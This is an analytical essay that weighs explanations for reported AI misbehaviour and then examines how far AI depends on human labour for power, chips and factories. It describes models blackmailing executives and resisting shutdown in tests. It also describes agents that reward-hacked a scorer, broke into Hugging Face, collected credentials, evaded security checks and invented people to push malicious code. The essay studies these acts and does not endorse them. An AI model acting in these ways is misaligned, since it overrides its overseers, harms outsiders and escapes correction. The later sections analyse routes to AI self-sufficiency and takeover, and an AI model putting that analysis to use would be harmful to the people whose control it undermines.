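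When Anthropic's researchers told the models not to endanger people and not to use personal affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent. Benjamin Wright, one of the researchers, called this a failure of training, but stressed that nobody monitored the agents' output in the experiment and that companies could add such monitoring.

The researchers also varied the agent's reasons for acting. In one version, the company's new direction conflicted with the agent's assigned goal, but the agent faced no threat of shutdown. All 16 models leaked confidential documents in at least some of these runs. In another version, the goals did not conflict, and the agent learned only that a better model with the same objectives would replace it. Models still resorted to blackmail.

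### Four explanations of the same act

An agent that threatens an executive may be using unethical means to do its job, or it may be pursuing some other goal. At least four explanations are possible, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Why the agent acts | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of the assigned task | The act helps with the job that people gave it | The conduct stops when it no longer helps with the job |
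| Reward hacking | The act earns a good score without the intended work | The agent neglects the real task and works on the scoring |
| Imitation of stories about AI | The situation resembles fiction in the model's training text | The conduct changes with the dramatic details while the incentives stay the same |
| A lasting aim to gain power | The agent wants control for purposes beyond the present task | It seeks power in unrelated tasks, even at a cost to them, and hides this from people |

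The agents' pursuit of their task explains well why they leaked documents, since they had a goal to protect and faced no threat to their existence. It doesn't explain why an agent would resort to blackmail when its replacement would have carried on the same work. In those runs, some models wrote that "self-preservation is critical", while others distrusted what the emails said about the new model. If they sincerely distrusted the emails, they may still have been protecting their task, but that doesn't explain why other models appealed only to self-preservation.

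A lasting aim to survive could explain why models threaten people in these tests, but so could imitation. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that fight to survive. A test in which a model faces deletion at five o'clock and discovers a guilty secret resembles one of those stories. Gomez's experiment lends some support to imitation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 used sensitive information to put pressure on people even when they had no conflict of goals and faced no imminent threat. An agent in that position has nothing to defend by threatening anyone, so imitation, or some other fault of training, is the likelier explanation for those two models.

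Anthropic's researchers also asked Claude to judge whether each scenario was a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs it judged real and in 6.5 per cent of those it judged a test. This makes it harder to dismiss the blackmail as playing along with an obvious exercise, and it raises the worry that tests understate what an agent would do in real situations. But because Claude sorted the runs itself, something in its reasoning on a particular run may have produced both the judgement and the blackmail, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of believing that the situation is real.

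### Shutdown during a maths test

Palisade Research, the other group, used a much simpler situation, with no villain or secret. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes how Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to call up each new one. Partway through, a notice warned that the next use of the command would run a script to shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

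Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since the models had been told to finish the problems and had no reason to think a shutdown would do more than interrupt the work. When a line in the prompt told models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was 67 per cent with a clearer version that covered the case where shutdown would interrupt the task, and 2 per cent when the prompt gave the shutdown priority over every other instruction. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* instead reported that stricter wording raised Grok 4's resistance from 93 to 97 per cent. The two accounts presumably describe different versions of the prompt, which suggests that small changes in wording can matter a great deal.

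Researchers at Google DeepMind then repeated the test on three leading models. When they kept the strong wording but explained that the models could comply by asking for the next problem as usual, the models stopped resisting. The resistance also disappeared when the researchers gave the reason for the shutdown, even though it was that a more capable system would replace them. If the models had been resisting in order to survive, learning that they were about to be wiped probably wouldn't have made them more willing to comply.

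Palisade's result therefore looks like pursuit of the assigned task under confusing instructions. It is still evidence of instrumental reasoning, because a model that avoids a shutdown to finish its problems is treating its own operation as a means to that end. But the motive was weak enough for a clear instruction to override it. Thorstad adds that nothing of consequence depended on the task and that most of the resistance came from a single model. The second point is only partly right, because Grok 4 was the outlier once the prompt asked for compliance, but the three most capable models all resisted without that request. That pattern is discouraging as models improve.

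*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* counts these two experiments, together with the evaluation company Apollo Research's 2024 tests of OpenAI's o1 model, as three independent lines of evidence for instrumental self-preservation. Different organisations ran them with different methods, but Anthropic and Palisade both chose situations that focused the agent's attention on shutdown. The agreement between their results is therefore weak evidence of how agents behave when nobody has threatened them. The events of July 2026 are better evidence of that.

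### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well an AI can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, each meant to work in isolation. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

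The fullest account of their motives is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the models write out before they act. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack.

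Each agent had instructions to break into a target program through one specified flaw, with a warning that any other method would fail. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible to complete that way. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they had to work.

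Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of the tasks without doing the work. But they expected the automated scorer to check how they had found the answer, so hundreds of them looked for ways to fool it. They broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up a check on how the agents found their answers.

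METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or the records of earlier attempts, 66 in acquiring shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly, and 21 in helping other agents. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR's staff had no time to check these labels carefully. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for the analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them.

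Reward hacking fits this evidence better than pursuit of the assigned task. An agent trying to do the task as assigned would have used the specified flaw or reported that it couldn't, but these agents focused on getting a pass. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". OpenAI's technical report emphasizes the search for ready-made solutions more than METR does, but finding one would also have let the agents pass without doing the intended work.

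OpenAI also found a possible source of the habit. During earlier training, one agent was told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and was rewarded for it, which made similar conduct more likely in future. OpenAI's review found that this general kind of cheating had increased over the training runs behind the incident, as had the probing of systems that the agents had no legitimate reason to access.

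METR found in August that the agents' transcripts often contain statements that the attack was outside the task. One agent noted this and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another declined to join because the activity was malicious, and a third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. These reservations rarely changed what the agents did. METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it. The findings are inconsistent with the suggestion in Fortune (2026) a month earlier that the models may not have considered the work cheating. They are compatible with a remark Fortune quoted from Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

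Very little of this resembles a struggle to survive. Several agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to wreck their own runs, so that others could learn from the results. One that still had a very large budget was reluctant to give it up, then reasoned that its own prospects were close to nil and that the sacrifice was rational. The task explanation doesn't fit this conduct well either, since an agent that gives up its own task to help strangers isn't pursuing it. OpenAI thinks the agents learned to collaborate from training with an official collaboration tool, in settings where working together helped. If so, this is goal misgeneralisation, as with the agent that kept collecting keys it no longer needed.

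The agents gathered things that a power-seeker would want, including credentials, internet access and, by 13 July, administrative control of an internal OpenAI service. METR is not sure what they used that control for, if anything. They often reasoned about evading automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from people. An agent with a lasting aim to gain power would have more reason to hide from the people who could stop it than from a marking program. Imitation may explain some of the drama in the messages, such as a demand that one volunteer accept "permadeath", but it doesn't explain why the tasks on the board were overwhelmingly ones that no model could solve. Agents merely acting out a story about rebel machines would have had no reason to wait for an impossible task.

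### AISI's 122 runs

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered another case about two weeks after the agents lost access to Hugging Face. On 28 July it noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in which seven models had to find their way through simulated networks. In 10 of the runs (about 8 per cent), an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

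Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. The other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. AISI recorded none in the 44 runs of the remaining five models. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public software project, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. The agent invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm.

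To measure the models' full ability, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The agents had not escaped to get online. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought that models with safety training needed that instruction. Scientific American reports that AISI regarded the Mythos case as its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive conduct towards a real person by an agent with no specific instruction to deceive.

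AISI thinks the agent was pursuing its task. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope, much as ExploitGym's impossible tasks had pushed OpenAI's agents towards cheating. Difficulty may make such behaviour more likely, but AISI says it doesn't fully explain what happened, because in other runs the agent acted the same way even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

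The security writer Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), a name that suits an agent granting a wish without regard for anyone else. Reward hacking explains this incident less well than the one at Hugging Face, since AISI describes agents trying to solve the challenge rather than to deceive its scoring. Imitation is harder to rule out, because AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people and when, if at all, it took them for part of a fictional exercise. If it thought they were characters in a hacking game, it might have invented false identities because hackers in such games do.

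One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. This is some evidence that an agent's influence can outlast a single run, as with the message board at OpenAI. But the messages were addressed to agents working on the same challenge. If agents doing unrelated work had used the accounts, a lasting aim would be a more serious possibility.

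### Whether the developers were simply careless

Many critics think companies are more to blame for the incidents than the machines are. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, objects to accounts of rogue agents scheming and colluding, and says "the blame lies with the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions". OpenAI's record strongly supports her view. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments.

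The dates in OpenAI's own report support this. In May an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrative control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and restarted its cyber tests two days later. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. AISI also admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as the models became more capable.

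Carelessness explains why nobody stopped the agents, but not what they tried to do, since a badly isolated agent would have caused no trouble if it had reported that its task was impossible. The critics could answer that OpenAI was also careless in training, where it rewarded the habits that caused the damage. That is a better argument, but it is no longer an alternative to misalignment as an explanation. According to the first account, developers will make errors that produce misaligned goals, and those errors will matter more as the systems become more capable.

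The critics have a stronger case when they warn against treating the tests as a guide to ordinary use. OpenAI reports that the tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. These results are preliminary and come from the company that makes the models, but like the shutdown experiments, they show that an agent's behavior depends heavily on its setup. An agent with a strong, fixed aim to gain power should be less sensitive to a change of prompt, unless it was hiding that aim.

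### Doing the task as instrumental reasoning

An agent that is only doing its task is not evidence for the sceptics. Omohundro expected trouble from a chess robot whose only goal was to win. An agent that collects credentials because they may help it pass a test is reasoning from an end to a means, which is all that instrumental convergence requires. The same is true of reward hacking, where the end is a high score instead of the task. On this view, evidence that the agents did not want power for its own sake is irrelevant, because the theory does not predict that they would.

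The reply is right about the kind of reasoning, but the strength and reach of that reasoning also matter. The incidents support Goal Pursuit but not Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because a test ends, and an agent has no use for Hugging Face's credentials once it has passed or failed. An agent with an open-ended goal would have no such stopping point. Nobody has observed what agents this capable would do if they had such a goal and a realistic chance of lasting control.

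Much also depends on whether instructions can restrain such reasoning. In the maths test, a sufficiently clear instruction nearly always worked. ExploitGym's agents also had a clear instruction, to use one flaw and no other, but they put enormous effort into getting round it. One difference is that the shutdown instruction in the maths test named the exact action the model was not to take. If developers have to foresee every harmful shortcut and forbid it by name, they will miss some, and a more capable agent will find more shortcuts. The problem is far more manageable if a general instruction to stay within bounds is enough, and OpenAI's preliminary figures suggest that it may largely be.

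Reward hacking may spread beyond tests. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* describes research from 2025 in which models trained in coding environments with loopholes learned to exploit them, then went on to wider misconduct, including sabotaging safety research and pretending to be aligned. A system could therefore start by cheating for a score and develop dispositions that look more like a lasting hostile aim, without anyone having intended either.

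To separate the explanations, researchers would need experiments that change one thing at a time. They could offer an agent credentials that are useless for its task and see whether it takes them. They could also leave it running after the task is complete, or set up the test so that taking power lowers its score. If the agent still sought control, task pursuit or reward hacking would be hard to accept as the explanation. To test for imitation, researchers could keep the incentives the same but replace the story of a threatened AI with a mundane one, such as a change of contractor. They could also train a model on text without stories about rebellious AI.

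The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered neither question. Its researchers could read what the main model had written but could not test it in new situations, because OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident and closed it to research.

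## What AI systems need from people to keep running

The agents that broke into Hugging Face collected passwords and used other people's servers, but they ran on chips that people had made, installed, cooled and supplied with electricity. An AI that seized power from people would still need that work done. If everyone vanished overnight, some of the missing work would matter within hours, and some only after years.

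### Electricity

A power grid stores little electricity, so supply has to match demand from one second to the next. Automatic controls make most of the small corrections. People deliver the fuel, answer alarms, repair the lines and decide whom to cut off when there isn't enough to go round. After a winter storm in February 2021, Texas couldn't generate enough power to meet demand, and grid operators had to disconnect customers, as Crump (2022) recounts in *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?*

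One of the more detailed estimates of how long a grid would last without staff comes from Una, a power engineer writing for the question-and-answer column The Straight Dope. In reply to a reader's question about zombies, Una went through the main types of power plant in the United States and Canada.

| Type of plant | What would stop it | Time it could run unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | The bunkers run out, or nobody answers a critical alarm, which comes every 1 to 3 hours | 12 to 18 hours |
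| Gas | The pipelines lose pressure | 1 to 3 days |
| Nuclear | Something happens that requires an operator | A few days to a week |
| Hydroelectric | Equipment breaks down | Days or weeks |

The grid would fail sooner than most of its plants. When one plant shuts down, voltage drops along the lines and protective devices disconnect more of the grid, which can shut down more plants. In August 2003, such a cascade shut down more than 265 plants within a few hours, even though staff were working to contain it. Una expects scattered blackouts after four to six hours with nobody at work, and most of both countries to be without power within 24. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also estimates that fuel-burning plants would run for 24 hours or less.

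These are informal estimates, and Una's dates from a time when coal supplied about half of US electricity. Coal's share has since fallen sharply, but gas has replaced much of it, so the change might add only a day or two to Una's estimate. In 2020, the companies that run grids worried that plants, substations and power lines could be damaged or stop working if too many essential workers caught COVID-19, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Powering Through the Pandemic*. Some European control centres had accommodation on site so that staff could isolate there, according to the University of Manchester's *How organisational resilience helps in dealing with COVID-19 and large-scale crises*.

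Data centres have backup generators, but these need people too. National Geographic found that most of the diesel generators at places such as hospitals and military bases would stop within a day or two if nobody refilled the tanks and checked the oil. A small local grid with solar panels or wind turbines, batteries and automatic controls could run much longer, perhaps for weeks or even years. An AI with time to prepare would want its chips connected to such a grid or to a hydroelectric dam.

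An AI might also run the control rooms itself. Una considers a slower disaster in which some operators stay at work, and the limits are much less severe. Coal plants have about 45 to 60 days of fuel on site and could stretch it to six months at lower output, and nuclear plants could run for perhaps a year before refuelling. Software that answered alarms and balanced the load might therefore keep the power on for months instead of hours. But software alone can't push coal onto the conveyor, which somebody does with a bulldozer at most coal plants, or refuel a reactor, which takes many specialists.

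### Cooling, networks and repairs

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, which pumps, fans and chillers have to remove. This equipment mostly runs automatically, but people still fix leaks and replace worn parts. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*, a 2024 survey, lists memory errors, broken connections between chips and unstable training speed among the effects of an overheated server room. If the cooling failed completely, the chips would slow down and then switch off to prevent damage, probably within minutes in a densely packed hall. Chips need cooling as urgently as they need electricity, and a blackout would stop both because the cooling equipment also runs on electricity.

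Network faults are less urgent because traffic can often take another route until a technician replaces the broken part. Meta recorded 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 chips, and Lockwood attributes 35 of them to network switches and cables. A data centre that lost its outside connections could still run its models, but they could no longer direct a factory or a power station elsewhere.

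Software now handles some of the recovery from computer failures. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) describes a Korean project that trained a model on 504 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. The system recorded 17 failures in 55 days, about one every three days. After a failure, software could restart the job automatically, trying again about every 11 minutes. Four of 12 such series of attempts succeeded, a higher rate than the 12.5 per cent for manual recovery, though the sample is small. Restarting a job doesn't mend a broken chip, and the project also kept three spare servers of eight chips each.

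Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois over two and a half years. Some errors cleared only after a manual reset or a reboot, and one recovery took 23 hours. One memory error lasted 17 days because nobody was monitoring the GPU and so nobody reset it. Engineers replaced GPUs that kept failing. For larger systems, the researchers estimate that operators would need 5 to 20 per cent more machines than the work requires, to cover failures. Software could probably do the resets, but replacing a GPU takes physical work and a supply of new ones.

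### How long the chips would last

If a fraction f of the chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the fraction still working after t years is (1 − f)^t. If 10 per cent failed each year, for example, about 53 per cent would still work after six years.

The right value of f is uncertain. Tom's Hardware estimated an annual failure rate of about 9 per cent from Meta's record of 148 interruptions caused by faulty GPUs and 72 caused by their memory. IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the manufacturer, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper about recovering from such faults. The lowest of these failure rates comes from Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reports that more than 90 per cent of Titan's best-cooled GPUs survived for six years,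 but survival fell to about 60 per cent among GPUs in the same cages that were furthest from the cold air.

| Source of the rate | Annual loss (f) | Left after 3 years | After 6 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan's best-cooled chips | 1.7% | 95% | 90% | 84% |
| Meta's training run | 9% | 75% | 57% | 39% |
| IBM, 2 per cent a month | 21.5% | 48% | 23% | 9% |
| IBM, 5 per cent a month | 46% | 16% | 2% | Under 1% |

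The rates for Meta and IBM are probably too high as measures of permanent loss, because some of the hardware would have worked again after a reset or repair. But with no people around, a fault that a technician could fix in ten minutes might disable a chip for good. The formula also assumes that f stays constant, whereas old equipment tends to fail more often, and one broken power unit can disable many healthy chips.

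Some much shorter estimates of chip lifespan measure how long a chip stays profitable. Fortune (2026) reports that the big technology companies write off their AI hardware over five or six years, and cites an analyst named Brightman who thinks it loses its economic value in about three. An old chip may no longer earn enough to cover its electricity bill, but it can still compute, and its physical lifespan is what would matter for an AI with no customers. Goedecke notes that Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 never to have retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

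Over the years, wear would therefore reduce the number of copies of a model that could run. It would disrupt training much earlier, because training a large model requires hundreds or thousands of chips to work in step, and one failure can interrupt the whole job. A finished model can run on a few servers, so an AI might lose the ability to train a successor long before its last copy stopped.

### Factories and mines

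Losing the chip factories would have no effect until the existing chips began to wear out, so the AI would have years to restart production. But it would have to restart a whole supply chain. Making a chip requires very pure quartz from specialised mines, factories that turn it into silicon wafers, and lithography machines that print circuits onto the wafers. Each of these depends on its own suppliers, which have suppliers of their own.

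Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, assumes that chip factories have already automated most of their routine work. They still need people because machines break or drift out of adjustment, and because some of what workers know isn't in any manual. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks still there. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan each know things such as which settings keep one particular machine from going wrong.

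Mines and cables pose a different problem because the work is spread across the world. If a factory needs a material from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the machinery can't. Lee also mentions loggers and the people who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the chain still depends on people. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who debated these questions with Lee, would like someone to map it, starting with the level of automation at power stations and at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips.

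In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes testing any sector of the economy by asking how much output would fall if nobody could work in it. For every major sector, she says, the answer is and always has been 100 per cent. Modern farm machinery makes a farmer vastly more productive, but it doesn't plough a field, sow it and bring in the harvest by itself. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which the loss first falls below 100 per cent, so that the machines could just about carry on alone. Most figures for automation measure how much machines add to people's work, so they can rise for a long time before a sector reaches adequacy.

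### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a milestone she calls a completely self-sufficient AI population. It would consist of AI systems and the chips, power stations, factories and robots that sustain them, and if every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". Besides keeping existing data centres running, the AIs would have to build new ones, find new materials as old sources ran out, and cope with threats such as solar storms.

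Whether an AI meets the definition depends on what people have installed as well as on how capable the AI is. If an AI could run a power station through robots, but people still did the work, their sudden death might leave it without enough robots to keep the station running. Cotra doesn't expect a long gap between AI being able to do such work and having the robots to do it. She thinks AI companies and chip makers would automate their own production as soon as they could, because that would be faster and cheaper.

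She designed the milestone with extinction in mind, because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy itself. She thinks a takeover could plausibly come sooner, while AI systems still depended on people for important physical work.

She wrote that such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Yamakawa (2024) gave a much longer estimate in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*. He listed 21 technologies that AI would need to survive alone and concluded that full independence could take more than a century. He based this on asking language models, including ChatGPT, to rate the difficulty of each technology on a five-point scale. The ratings reflect what chatbots of the time had absorbed about engineering, so they are weak evidence about the technologies themselves.

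### Ten years or fifty

Cotra repeated her forecast in her debate with Lee, which the magazine Asterisk published in 2026 (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*). Lee's median forecast for self-sufficient AI is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years, and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never arriving.

Lee and Cotra disagree about what is holding robots back. Lee points to the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, a harder task for a robot than dancing. Cotra thinks software is the bigger obstacle, as she believes it was for self-driving cars, and that better software would make existing robot bodies far more useful. Lee partly agrees, because he thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs, perhaps after people had redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

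Lee worries at least as much about durability. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't worth buying, however skilled it is. Six years before the debate, Lee wrote an article suggesting that small delivery robots would soon appear on pavements everywhere. They worked well but have spread slowly, and he suspects that repairs and thin profit margins are part of the reason.

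Lee expects that once engineers have built a robot that can do everything a person can, it will take another 10 to 20 years to produce between 100 million and a billion of them. Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate if production were doubling every year, as people do with solar panels and batteries. He accepted that manufacturing costs fall predictably once growth is under way, but he doubted that anyone could predict when robots would become reliable enough for that growth to continue. He said that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 per cent of situations ten years ago, and that nobody could tell how long the rest would take.

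Cotra replied that companies would train AI systems to do the work that relies on the Taiwanese specialists' unwritten factory knowledge, because that would be profitable. A sufficiently intelligent AI could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her forecast relies heavily on AI becoming much better at learning from little experience. She told 80,000 Hours that AI would probably surpass the best human experts at all computer-based work in the early 2030s. It could then use human labour to build robots, and within a year or two it might be making its own chips and gathering the raw materials for them.

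Lee is less sure that profit will lead to full automation. A chip factory without staff would save on wages, but it might not produce chips any faster. Cotra answered that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, so there is strong pressure to build more factories and find a way to staff them. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that expertise is the constraint. He also expects specialised machines to take over 95 to 99 per cent of a job while a person does the rest, because that will usually be cheaper than a robot that can do everything.

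This last argument seems to me the strongest on Lee's side, because self-sufficiency requires automating the final 1 per cent, and a company may gain little from doing so. But it holds only if robots remain more expensive than people for the odd jobs. Cotra expects the same general-purpose robots to do many different odd jobs, much as one language model now writes code, essays and answers to history questions. She also thinks a superintelligent AI might invent something else, such as microscopic machines that copy themselves as bacteria do. Lee thinks that might take decades.

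### Humanoid robots in late 2026

Both said they would watch how many humanoid robots companies build and how well the robots work. Shipments have grown quickly. Chinese manufacturers shipped 14,400 in 2025, about eight in ten of the world's total, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*. Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

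If manufacturers ship 50,000 robots in 2026 and double their output every year, they will make about 50 million in 2036, for a total of about 100 million by then. That would reach the bottom of Lee's range within Cotra's ten years, if none of the robots had worn out. Output is currently more than doubling each year, but it started from a very small number, and ten doublings in a row would be remarkable for any heavy machine.

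Few of the robots do useful work so far. Counterpoint attributes most of the growth to services such as shops, amusement parks and public transport, and describes the use of robots in factories and warehouses as mainly experimental. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025 but the number working was in the low thousands. Buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment. Agility Robotics, which has one of the industry's longest commercial records, sold no robots in the first half of 2026.

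City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese factory where about a dozen humanoids load parts for car wheels. Each load takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds and a skilled worker about 15. The robots succeed more than 98 per cent of the time, which at that pace could mean a failure about every half hour. In a year they handled 60,000 parts in about 1,000 running hours. Those hours must be the group's combined total, since one robot could load that many parts in about 600 hours. Each robot therefore did roughly two weeks' work. According to the article, harder jobs in car production, such as welding and fitting wiring, are at least eight years away.

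Other machines are getting better at delicate work, including work on the hardware AI runs on. At a Shanghai trade fair, AgiBot showed a robot inserting optical connectors of the kind used in data centres, to within millimetres, while Flexiv's robotic arms plugged memory cards and cooling fans into running servers. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* also reports that a factory in the city already uses Flexiv's system for the memory cards. A robot that can do this could presumably replace some failed parts in a data centre, removing one reason to keep technicians there. But Flexiv's arms are specialised equipment that people still have to look after.

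Plans for the next few years vary widely. According to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica*, Tesla has begun producing its Optimus robot and aims to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, but it is keeping this year's units for its own tests, and Elon Musk calls reliability a central obstacle. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoids in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed. So far the growth in numbers supports Cotra's view, but the record of work and repairs looks more like what Lee expected.

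### How few people would be enough

An AI might still need people, but not many of them, and not experts. Cotra suggests a weaker milestone, in which AI supplies all the knowledge and a limited workforce does the physical work. The workers would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything that people do, though he hopes nobody would tolerate it.

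Cotra and Lee agree that AI needs a very large workforce today. Cotra guesses tens of millions, and Lee didn't dispute it. But she thinks the number could fall to thousands while AI still needed some people, with millions of robots doing nearly all the physical work. Lee first estimated tens of millions for the weaker milestone, but later said he didn't know whether it would be millions or even hundreds of millions, only that it would be far more than thousands.

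Much of the difference depends on whether the leftover work can be gathered into a few places. Suppose the chain needs 30 million workers and machines take over 99 per cent of their work. The rest would fill 300,000 full-time jobs, and cutting that to 3,000 would take 99.99 per cent automation. Even these figures assume that one worker can do the tasks left over from many jobs. If every mine, substation and stretch of cable needs a person nearby for the rare task machines can't do, the number of workers depends on the number of sites, and most of those workers will be idle most of the time. Cotra's figure of thousands of workers would require robots that seldom got stuck, or a much more compact industry than today's.

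The workers would also need food, water and medical care. In *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*, Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2025) estimate that the United States needs up to about 45 million workers for basic functioning, 28 million of them in farming and health care. An AI that needed tens of millions of workers would have to keep much of an ordinary economy running to support them, whereas it could feed a few thousand from a warehouse for years. Cotra wants researchers to track the number of people an AI would need as it shrinks, because once it reaches the thousands, an AI could find enough workers by coercing a small group or recruiting volunteers.

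## Whether needing people would restrain an AI

An AI that depends on tens of millions of workers has an obvious reason not to kill them. The research group AI Impacts (2023) made this case in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, where TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society. The group was responding to Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with such a system looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts accepts that humanity could lose in this way, but argues that the AI would then stop working too, because nobody would be left to run the power stations, replace broken parts or make new chips.

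### Four ways out for the AI

AI Impacts grants that the AI could learn to do all the work itself, but says it would need to test its skills along the whole supply chain before relying on them. Otherwise its future would depend on work it had never done. Good robot hands wouldn't be enough, because most people have fully capable hands and still find particular skills hard to learn.

The AI could run those tests before it attacked anyone. AI Impacts replies that people would notice. A chip factory or a power grid is harder to hide than a lie about the AI's goals. This reply assumes that what people saw would alarm them. But if companies automate chip-making because it is profitable, as Cotra expects, the AI's owners will run the tests themselves and welcome success, so the AI won't need to arrange any in secret.

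An AI could also force or persuade people to keep working until it no longer needed them. AI Impacts thinks this would be much harder than winning over a small, chosen group, since the workers live all over the world and the AI would need all the relevant ones to cooperate. But most of them would only have to keep going to work. A technician at a quartz mine already works for owners she has never met, and might not know or care that an AI had come to control the company.

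Lastly, the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts answers that an AI with long-term goals needs to survive to pursue them, and that one without such goals has less reason to seize power. It admits that some people kill others and then themselves, so the possibility remains. Its answer also does not cover goals that killing everyone would itself achieve. For example, an AI with the literal aim of minimising future warming caused by humans would no longer need chips once everyone was dead.

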